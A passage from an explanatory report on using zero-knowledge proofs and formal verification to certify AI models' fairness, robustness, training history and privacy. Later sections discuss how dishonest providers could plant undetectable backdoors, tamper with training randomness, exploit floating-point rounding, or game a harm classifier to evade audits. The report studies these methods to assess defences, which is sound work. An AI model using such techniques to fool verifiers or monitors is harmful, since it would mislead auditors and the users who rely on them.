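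FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes per customer on a credit dataset, but its networks had at most ten hidden units. When Zhong and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier with 20 units per layer, four of five attempts ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GB. On a network both systems could handle, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, but FairProof's proofs were much smaller and faster to check. FairProof also reveals how many walls the search visited.

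*FairZK* (2025) handles much larger models by proving a different claim. It calculates a bound on fairness from the weights and aggregate information about the inputs. Proving this bound for a model with 47 million weights took 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues describe the result as a weaker bound on global fairness. It therefore doesn't show whether a different gender would have changed the decision for a particular customer.

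### Sampling the region

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025), a thesis at Emory University, avoids the search. Its method uses verifiable random numbers to generate test inputs, and the provider proves the network's output on them. The randomness stops the provider from choosing only inputs on which the model behaves well. Han tested the method on small synthetic networks, where it could distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

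This takes much less computation, but the result is a claim about only most of the region. Suppose the first toy network had a defect in a square with sides of 0.002 in one corner of its region. The region has sides of 0.2, so the defect takes up one part in 10,000, and 1,000 random points would all miss it about 90% of the time.

Random sampling is more likely to miss an attack when the model's input has more dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If an attack works only when every pixel lies in a particular half of its permitted range, a random point has a 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ chance of triggering it. No feasible number of samples would find such an attack, but a valid bound on the region would rule it out.

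A probabilistic claim can still be useful against accidental errors such as sensor noise. *PROVEN* (2018) builds on CROWN-type bounds and calculates how likely random changes to the input are to alter the classification. With 99.99% confidence instead of certainty, it can certify a larger radius than a worst-case analysis. But this guarantee doesn't help against someone who chooses the changes deliberately.

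### How far local certificates extend

A certificate at x₀ applies only within distance ε of x₀. Covering all possible MNIST images would take 5⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁵⁴⁸) neighbourhoods of radius 0.1. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but nobody has an exact description of the meaningful ones.

An auditor can instead combine robustness proofs with the commit-sample-prove protocol. The auditor draws 10,000 images, and the provider proves robustness wherever it can. If the provider succeeds for 66% of them, it would almost certainly succeed for at least 64% of future images from the same source. For PANDA's largest digit classifier, the proofs would take about 26 days on one core, or a few hours on 200 cores.

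For image classifiers, the certified share can be low even without the extra computation of zero-knowledge proofs. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks that Kaulen trained specifically to be easy to certify. With changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but the tool could also prove robustness for only 66.0% of the images. With changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. For a wider network with changes of up to 2/255, 14.3% of the cases were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

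The provider could also issue a certificate for each request. This gives some protection against inputs that an attacker has already altered. If the model gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the altered input, and the attacker changed each number by at most ε, the model would have given the same answer for the original input. The model may still be wrong on both inputs.

These methods are better suited to networks with few inputs, because a region can cover all of a network's operating conditions. The competition includes an aircraft collision detection network with five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part. Some of the requirements for the latter are rules of the form "if the readings lie in these ranges, the estimate must lie in that one". Such requirements come from engineers and have a clear meaning, whereas the choice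 of ε for an image is often somewhat arbitrary.

### Rounding errors

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this rounding can invalidate a guarantee. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that violate robustness claims made by a complete verification tool, which in theory should always reach the correct answer. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete tool give wrong results.

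A bound proved correctly in exact arithmetic can fail on the deployed network because of rounding. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 for x between 0.4 and 0.6. In exact arithmetic, the output is x, so it is always at least 0.4. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every x in the range.

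Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended this attack to networks that detect where they are running. Such a network can behave well under the verification tool's order of additions and badly under the deployed system's. All the tools they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that finding valid bounds for the deployed network takes significantly more computation.

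For an honest provider, this is usually a minor problem. The first toy network's output is at least 0.1 in exact arithmetic, so it stays positive unless rounding errors reach 0.1. Ordinary errors in such a small network are many thousands of times smaller. A verifier could therefore demand a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. In the toy network, changing both inputs by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. The output at the centre is 0.3, so it can't fall below 0.1 anywhere in the region, which leaves a margin of 0.1 for rounding errors.

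The attacks matter more when the provider may be dishonest and keeps its weights secret, because nobody else can look for suspicious values such as 100,000,000. The provider could add a range check showing that no weight exceeds 100 in size. This would rule out the simple network above, but four layers that each multiply by 100 could produce the same large number.

Serving the integer model would avoid the floating-point gap. But *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) notes that the fixed-point numbers in zero-knowledge proofs lose precision too, so the bounds would still have to be valid for that model.

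In 2026 the competition's organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples, because earlier tolerances could let two contradictory answers both count as correct. They now run each counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

### Language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. That is about 48 times as many as in PANDA's largest test, but a small fraction of the 400 billion in Llama 4 Maverick. The tools are also less capable than the number of weights suggests, since some of the VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel.

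Language models are transformers, but the competition's two transformers are tiny, with only two or three layers. They classify CIFAR-10 images with only about 60% and 62% accuracy, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Research on verifying larger text models has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on one such method, ZonoGPT.

PANDA's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. It takes 226 seconds for four layers of 1,024 units. By extrapolation, a network with 100 layers of 8,192 units would take about 2.3 years on one core, which is feasible on a large cluster. But a language model has a separate set of units for every token. With 1,024 tokens, each layer has 8.4 million units, and the same extrapolation gives about 2.5 billion years. A method designed for transformers could avoid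 much of this work by exploiting repeated weights. Even then, the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything, because their errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

Most safety requirements for language models also don't have the form these proofs need. "Never give instructions for a weapon" applies to all requests for such instructions, and two such requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. No radius around one request covers the others without also covering harmless texts. Nor can anyone write "contains weapon instructions" as a set of inequalities on the output. The provider could try to prove that "Sorry" always scores highest as the first token, but the model might still give the instructions after that token.

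A robustness proof could cover limited changes of wording. If each of 20 words in a request has five acceptable choices, there are about 95 trillion versions, too many to test individually. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so one region could contain all the versions. The region would also contain many points that don't correspond to any text. If the model fails at one of those points, the guarantee can't be proved, even if no real request causes a problem.

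Small classifiers that screen requests, like the two text classifiers in PANDA's tests, are a more realistic target. In the competition's version of that benchmark, the network has about 4,000 weights and takes only 30 numbers as input, so a separate program has to convert each sentence into those numbers first. A certificate for the classifier doesn't cover that program. An attacker could look for a rewording that changes the 30 numbers by more than ε, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

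## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training shows that a model's weights came from running a stated algorithm on committed data, whereas test scores and region guarantees are claims about the finished model. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost* that without such a proof, a dishonest provider could write the weights by hand, mix in unauthorised data or skip part of the training.

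The statement contains two commitments, one to the weights and one to the training data. The provider proves that it knows weights W, data S and random numbers r, ρ₁ and ρ₂ for which all of these hold:

- Commit(W; ρ₁) = com_W
- Commit(S; ρ₂) = com_S
- Train(S, r) = W

The procedure Train has to fix everything else that affects the result, such as the number of steps and the starting weights. If the provider could choose the starting weights, it could take a model it had already trained on any data and run one step on a record that the model already gets right. The step would change nothing, and the provider could prove that the model came from a dataset with a single harmless record.

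### One training step

In the dosing example, the model recommends 3 units for the patient (1, 1) instead of the prescribed 2, and one training step changes the weights from (4, −1) to (3, −2). The step subtracts the gradient, 1 × (1, 1), which gives the direction and size of the correction. The step uses only sums and products, so the provider can encode it directly. In a larger network, a backward pass traces the error from the output back through every layer. For each matrix product in the forward calculation, the backward pass computes two more, one for the correction to the layer's weights and one for the error passed to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as running the model.

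A ReLU also affects the backward pass, where it lets the error through only if its input on the way forward was positive. Sun, Bai and colleagues, in *zkDL*, have the prover commit to two helper values for each ReLU input z. These are its size m and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof then checks three equations:

- z = m(2s − 1)
- forward output = m × s
- error passed back = incoming error × s

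If z is 3, then m = 3 and s = 1, so the output is 3 and the error passes through. If z is −3, then m = 3 and s = 0, so the output and the error passed through are both 0. The prover also has to show that s is 0 or 1 and that m is not negative. Otherwise, for z = −3, it could use m = −3 and s = 1, which satisfy the first equation but give an output of −3 instead of 0.

### From one step to a full run

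The proof must show that each training step starts with the weights that the previous step produced. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this recursively. After each step, the prover commits to the new weights and produces a proof that the step is correct and that a valid proof exists for all earlier steps. The verifier needs only the latest proof, which is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training was.

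Producing these proofs takes much longer. For a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights, Kaizen needed 15 minutes to prove each training step of 16 images. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days.

In the system built by Sun and colleagues, the prover first commits to the values at every layer and step. The proof then doesn't have to follow the order of training, so the prover can stack similar matrix products from many layers and steps and prove them together. The system took less than a second to prove each training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and 64 images per step. The proof grows with the number of steps, but less than proportionally.

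Proving training is much harder than proving inference because training runs for a long time, depends on its own earlier results, often uses randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, is easier to prove. VeriLoRA proves steps of a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to a model. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a language model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

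For some models, checking the result of training takes less work than repeating the training. ZKBoost covers XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The prover starts with the finished trees and runs every training record through them to find the score after each tree. It can then handle the trees in parallel, showing that every split in each tree was the best one available for those records.

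Proving with ZKBoost that a 100-tree model was trained correctly took 19 minutes for a dataset of 569 medical records and 22 minutes for one of about 30,000 credit-card customers. The slowest of three datasets took 53 minutes. ZKBoost uses whole-number arithmetic, which changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the proof is interactive, so it convinces only the auditor who takes part, and the two sides have to exchange 52 to 154 GB of data.

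zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system that Liang and colleagues used for their test scores, is named for proofs of training, but it proves only a model's score. A provider that had bought the model or written the weights by hand could produce the same proof. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their system is fast because it leaves training out, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

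Their system can also show that a model scores better than an earlier committed version, which is indirect evidence of training. They cite results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A regulator who cares only about what a model can do may find this comparison more useful than the model's training history.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
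|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights | One training step, linked to all earlier ones | 15 minutes |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | One training step | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | The whole training run | 19–53 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | A score, without any training | 41–59 seconds (estimate) |

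### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. They aim to add only a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate that they cite put the overhead at about 500,000 times. Their design saves most of the work by proving random samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a secret specification of the training procedure.
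2. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Devices on the network connections record hashes of the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a training run afterwards.
3. An auditor picks random steps and random entries in the intermediate results.
4. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the selected entries follow from the committed data and weights.

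The rerun must reproduce the original results to the last bit. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, because the order of additions varies from run to run. Forcing a fixed order is the largest expense. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost of training, and that the total added cost would be about 2% to 10%. They estimate that the proofs would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

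Sampling makes the guarantee weaker than Kaizen's. A check of 4,605 random entries is almost certain to detect a change to at least 1% of all entries, but it would miss a change to one in a million entries 99.5% of the time. Likewise, if a developer tampered with 100 of a run's million steps, an auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would miss all the tampered ones about 90% of the time. Sampling is probably good enough to verify how much computing power a run used, but a small number of tampered steps might be enough to give a model a hidden trigger.

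The system is still a proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. They consider the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has yet proved it in zero knowledge for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning after pre-training. The lack of support for reinforcement learning is a serious gap for safety claims, because developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests mostly after pre-training.

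### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. It is the safety property best suited to a proof of training, because its definition refers to the training procedure. A procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible models,

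Pr[Train(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in training. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including a patient's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the model can therefore learn very little about whether the patient was in the data.

Inspecting the finished weights can't establish this, because a private procedure and a careless one can both produce the weights (3, −2). The standard private procedure, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient and then adds random noise. In the dosing example, the gradient (1, 1) has length 1.41. With a limit of 1, it shrinks to about (0.71, 0.71), and the noise has to be large enough to hide a correction of that size. The provider must not be able to choose the noise, because it could choose zero.

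Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a provider prove that it ran DP-SGD correctly on committed data. Liang and colleagues report that the proof took about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 weights, and that the auditor had to stay online throughout.

Luck and colleagues found that even this guarantee can fail when the provider controls the data. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide one record, so it protects a person only if that person contributes one record. If the same record appears k times, the privacy parameter for that person rises from ε to as much as kε. With ε = 0.1 and 50 copies, the limit on how much more likely that person's data can make an outcome rises from a factor of 1.1 to about 148. The proof is still valid because the provider followed the procedure. An honest provider could cause the same problem by accident, for example by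 training on hospital data that has a new record for every visit.

For accuracy scores, the auditor can fix the problem by choosing fresh test cases after the provider has committed. That doesn't help here because the provider chooses the training data. An auditor could try to extract private records from the finished model, but Luck and colleagues note that such tests often need a lot of computing power. Even if the attempt fails, a better attack might succeed.

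Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a personal key. The provider would then prove that every training record has a valid signature and that no two records use the same key. This would prevent duplicates only if someone made sure that each key belonged to a different real person. If the provider could register invented people, it could attach their signatures to copies of a real patient's record. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version, and a proof that it stops other kinds of data manipulation, to future work. The idea suits hospital or bank records much better than text from the web, because most of its authors will never sign what they write.

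### Claims about computing power and training data

A claim that training stayed within a limit on computing power is also a claim about process. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and relies on developers to report their own totals. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that it is below a declared limit. This would show that the committed run stayed within the limit, but not that the developer had no other runs.

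Proving a claim such as "no hazardous data was used" requires a complete inventory of the data and a definition of "hazardous" that a computer can check. A full proof of training provides most of the inventory. If the starting weights come from a public random seed and the proof covers every step, training used no data outside the committed dataset. Spot checks give less assurance because the unchecked steps could have used other data. A proof of fine-tuning doesn't cover the data used to train the original model. Even with a complete inventory, hazardous knowledge can enter indirectly through text written by another AI model that was trained on hazardous data.

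The definition is harder to provide. A regulator could publish a list of banned documents, and the provider could prove that none of them is in the dataset, but a reworded copy would pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the dataset inside the proof. As with rare failures, a clean sample of 10,000 could still come from a dataset with about 3 flagged documents in every 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion. To show there are none, the provider would have to prove the classifier's result for every document, and the classifier could still make mistakes. The provider could also test documents on the public classifier in advance and keep hazardous ones that it misses.

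Proving that all the data came from approved sources is easier, and Melissaris and colleagues list this among the uses of such proofs. A statistics office could publish a commitment to its census records, and the provider could prove that every training record is among them. The verifier would have to trust the statistics office, but nobody would need to define every kind of hazardous text.

The inventory also remains useful after training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the provider first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can later ask for more proofs about either. If a regulator learns of a new dangerous document a year later, it can ask whether the dataset contained that document, and the provider doesn't need to prove the training again.

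### Training history and behaviour

A proof of training doesn't by itself show that a model behaves safely. If the record in the dosing example had wrongly listed 20 units instead of 2, the same training step would have produced the weights (21, 16). The provider could prove this step just as easily, but the model would recommend 100 units for the patient (4, 1). Excluding hazardous documents doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either, since a capable model may be able to work out dangerous instructions from ordinary chemistry textbooks.

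Some training procedures do guarantee a behaviour. Suppose the training algorithm resets w₂ to zero whenever it becomes positive. The finished model will then never raise a dose because of kidney damage, and a proof of training would establish this. But the provider could prove the same thing with one range check on the final weights, using far less computation. A proof of training is needed only for claims about the training history, such as those about privacy, data sources and computing power.

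For other safety claims, a proof of training is probably most useful as evidence against deliberate tampering. Random tests would probably miss a hidden trigger that someone wrote directly into the weights, but a proof that covers every training step from a random start would rule this out. The provider could still have planted a trigger through the training data, so someone the verifier trusts would have to inspect that data. This is feasible for 30,000 credit records, but no team of inspectors could read the training data of a large language model.

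## Whether the proved property amounts to safety

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a model meets a written requirement, called the specification. Premise 4 of the argument from a proof to safety is that the specification captures what safety requires.

### Proxies, gaps and conflicts

Suppose a regulator wants fewer overdoses and certifies a hospital's model if blood tests reveal few of them. If the model also decides which patients get tested, it could halve the number found by ordering half as many tests, while just as many patients receive too much of the drug. Overdoses found by blood tests are a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and usually tracks the one that matters. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a proxy for harm can agree with people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it when a system optimises for the proxy.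 This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and a valuable certificate gives the provider a reason to optimise for the proxy.

A specification can also be incomplete. The dosing model's limit of 12 units covers the size of each dose but not the time between doses, so a model that recommended 12 units every hour would still be certified.

Requirements can also conflict, and common definitions of fairness are a well-known case. Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

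| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model has equal error rates, because it approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups. But it approves a smaller share of group B, and approved applicants in group B are much less likely to repay. Equal error rates, equal approval rates and equal repayment among approved applicants are all common definitions of fairness. The lender could prove that its secret model meets the first definition, and a critic could still correctly call the model unfair under the other two.

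A more accurate model wouldn't resolve the conflict. Even a perfect one would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Let a be the share of good borrowers that a model approves, b the share of bad borrowers it approves, and p the share of good borrowers in the group. The approval rate is then b + (a − b)p. If a and b are the same in both groups but p is not, the approval rates are equal only when a = b. The decisions are then unrelated to repayment, so the share of approved applicants who repay is p, which differs between the groups. Only a model that approves nobody meets all three definitions exactly, because it has no approved applicants to compare. A proof of fairness is therefore meaningful only after someone has chosen a definition or decided how large a difference to permit.

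### A perfect record from a harm classifier

Suppose a provider commits to a language model with weights W and to a harm classifier with weights V. The classifier, g, is a second model that rates each reply as safe or harmful. An auditor draws 10,000 requests, and for each request xᵢ the provider proves that

- f(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ
- g(V, xᵢ, yᵢ) = safe

The proofs show that the committed model can produce these answers and that the committed classifier rates each of them safe. They don't show that the classifier can recognise harm, because a classifier that rates every text safe would produce the same perfect record with equally valid proofs. They also don't show what happens when people act on the answers, because the two equations describe only computations.

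A much better classifier would not close that last gap. "Take another 10 units now" is good advice for a patient who has missed a dose, but dangerous for one who took 10 units an hour ago and didn't mention it. The classifier receives the same text in both cases, so it gives the same rating and is wrong in one of them. Someone could also split a request for weapon instructions into ten ordinary-looking questions, and each answer might be correctly rated safe on its own.

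As calculated earlier, a classifier that misses 20% of every kind of harmful reply raises the auditor's upper limit on the rate of harmful replies from 3 to almost 4 in 10,000. Suppose instead that it catches 98% of harmful replies in English but only 10% in a less common language, and that all the model's harmful replies are in that language. The limit then rises to about 30 in 10,000, but an auditor who had measured the classifier's accuracy only on English text would have calculated a limit of about 3.

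The error can be far larger if the provider uses the classifier to select its answers. Suppose that, for some dangerous request, 90% of the model's replies are harmful and 10% are refusals. The provider generates replies with different random seeds until the classifier rates one safe, then sends it. The classifier passes all the refusals, or 10% of the replies generated, but it also passes a fifth of the harmful ones, or another 18%. So 18 of every 28 replies that pass, or 64%, are harmful.

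Selecting replies this way reduces harm, since 90% would be harmful without it. But because the provider discards every reply the classifier flags, all the replies customers receive pass the classifier, no matter how many are harmful. The auditor would have to grade the replies by another method, preferably one whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to include the outside world in the proof. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

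- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. (In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would do this work.)

A world model lets a specification relate a system's inputs to outcomes, rather than only to the system's outputs.

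In the dosing example, suppose that more than 24 units of the drug in the body is dangerous, and that the body removes half of the drug between doses. Each dose is at most 12 units, so if the level after one dose is c, the level after the next is at most c/2 + 12. If c is at most 24, so is the next level. A patient who starts with none of the drug has at most 12 units after the first dose, so the level never exceeds 24, however long the treatment lasts. The provider has to prove only the 12-unit limit in zero knowledge. The rest of the argument is public, and a pharmacologist can dispute it without seeing the model's weights.

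A pharmacologist might well dispute the assumption that the body removes half of the drug between doses. The model (3, −2) recommends 8 units per dose for a patient in weight class 4 with kidney damage 2. If the damaged kidneys remove only a quarter of the drug between doses, the levels after successive doses are 8, 14, 18.5, 21.9 and 24.4. The level passes the danger threshold at the fifth dose, although every recommended dose is within the proved limit.

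Advocates of this approach argue that the alternative relies on the same sort of assumptions without writing them down. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The researchers also expect that once a good specification and scalable verification methods exist, checking each new system should require far fewer resources.

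Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the strongest claims. They argue that proof is the best tool for controlling an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Checking a proof also takes little computation and doesn't require trust in whoever found it. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets a requirement, and people could rely on the program after checking the proof. Humans would write the requirement with help from AI, and secure hardware would run only code that came with a proof. The paper lists zero-knowledge proofs among the things such hardware could check.

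However, Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about today's language models. They describe the inner workings of these models as too messy to verify easily, and they think the proven programs will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI tools would write this code by extracting what a network has learned. So even if their approach works, it won't necessarily provide certificates for the secret weights of a large language model.

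### Proofs about the physical world

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers can prove that a medical program follows its design, but the patient's recovery also depends on biology and the nurse's actions. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body and detailed measurements to put into that model. Proving that information isn't misleading is harder still, since a genuine photograph can deceive people when it has the wrong caption. AI systems that are good at proving theorems would help with the proofs, but the difficult part in these cases is building the world model and writing the specification.

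Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also want the guarantee to reflect the model's uncertainty. In their simplest example, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% for 100 doses but only 37% for 1,000. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and evidence from familiar situations may not apply to new ones.

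They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This argument seems to skip a step. Reliable planning suggests that such a model can exist, perhaps inside the AI system, but not that people could read it or prove theorems with it. An attacker also needs to predict only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan that could work.

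A better reply is to prove a narrower property. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that doesn't carry a digital signature from a biosafety authority. The proof would then cover only the signature check and involve no biology. The authority would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but it could use the same experts and methods as today.

Defenders of formal methods also point out that bridges stand for decades although nobody simulates every atom. Engineers follow design rules based on well-tested models, and a computer could check that a design obeys them. But these rules work partly because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably find a design that satisfied every rule. So the same specification can be good evidence about an honest provider but poor evidence about a dishonest one, and zero-knowledge certificates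 are mainly for people who can't assume the provider is honest.

Critics also object that a proof about a design doesn't show that the machine in front of you follows the design. For hosted AI models, the methods described earlier largely resolve this objection, since a customer can check that an output came from the committed weights. But someone still has to inspect a synthesiser or an infusion pump to check that it follows its design.

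Researchers still disagree about how far learned world models can support guarantees. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that as AI agents act, they should build models that can be formally analyzed, so that they can detect and correct departures from the specification. It cites work on learned models whose error researchers can measure. Yu (2026) cautions in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors at any stage from observation to feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. In the dosing example, the assumption that the body removes half the drug could be correct for 95% of patients, but the other 5% could all be people with kidney damage, who most need the guarantee.

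### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the specification consists of tests, a dishonest provider could also satisfy it with a model that contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from a malicious company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because honest applications almost never contain the right alteration.

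They prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two settings:

- If the tester can only query the model, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and the altered model differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the tester can also see the weights and the training data, the result covers two specific training methods, both for networks with one hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For one method, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, which is also the basis of much encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random network is hard.

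"Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. An exhaustive search could find a backdoor, but it would take impractically long for a realistic model. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature-based one survive it.

The result for models that the tester can only query is especially relevant to zero-knowledge certificates, because hiding the weights puts the verifier in that position. As with any hidden trigger, a certificate for the average error rate stays valid but gives no protection against someone who has the key. The theorem also implies that neither expert testers nor an AI system searching for failures can find the backdoor with realistic amounts of computing power.

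The result for models with visible weights also limits what region guarantees can achieve. Suppose a sound, efficient method could certify that honest models of the affected kinds are robust. It would have to reject the backdoored versions, because almost every input to them has a close neighbour with a different output. Running the method would then distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which contradicts the theorem. So a sound, efficient method can certify almost none of the honest models of these kinds. Any robustness certificate that a sound method produces is still valid, and it may still be possible to check small networks exhaustively.

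This theorem covers only simple networks, but later work extends it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a related kind of backdoor can be almost impossible to detect in a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer, even for a tester who has all the weights and unlimited computing power. The paper also describes a 2024 construction that covers some language models but is far from practical. These results don't show that any deployed model has a backdoor, only that passing tests can't rule one out.

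A proof of training can help only if it also covers the random numbers. In the constructions for visible weights, the malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the randomness. The previous section's claim that a proof from a random start rules out triggers written into the weights therefore holds only if the provider couldn't choose the start. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. They regard this as a solution mainly for customers who specify the whole training procedure and buy only computing power. A provider that also chooses the data or designs the algorithm has other opportunities to plant a backdoor.

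### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

A simplified version works for the dosing model if doctors know that the correct dose is a weighted sum of the two inputs. Suppose a backdoored model recommends 40 units instead of 10 for the patient (4, 1). The hospital randomly splits (4, 1) into two inputs, such as (3, 1) and (1, 0), and adds the model's answers for them, 7 and 3, to get 10. Another split, into (2, 0) and (2, 1), gives 6 + 4 = 10. If the model is right on most inputs, the most common total over several random splits will very probably be correct. Tampering with the answer for (4, 1) doesn't help an attacker, because the hospital never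 asks the model for it.

The method uses only the model's answers, so it would work for a customer who can't see the weights. But every answer must come from the same model, which the provider can show with a commitment and proofs of inference.

The hospital also has to know something about the structure of the correct answers. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover cases where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). Even in these cases, they guarantee only that the cleaned system behaves essentially like one built without the suspect model, with good average accuracy. It can still be wrong about a particular patient. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models. Nobody knows a comparable structure for the correct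 answer to an open-ended question, so the defence doesn't yet extend to chatbots.

### Requirements that people can write down exactly

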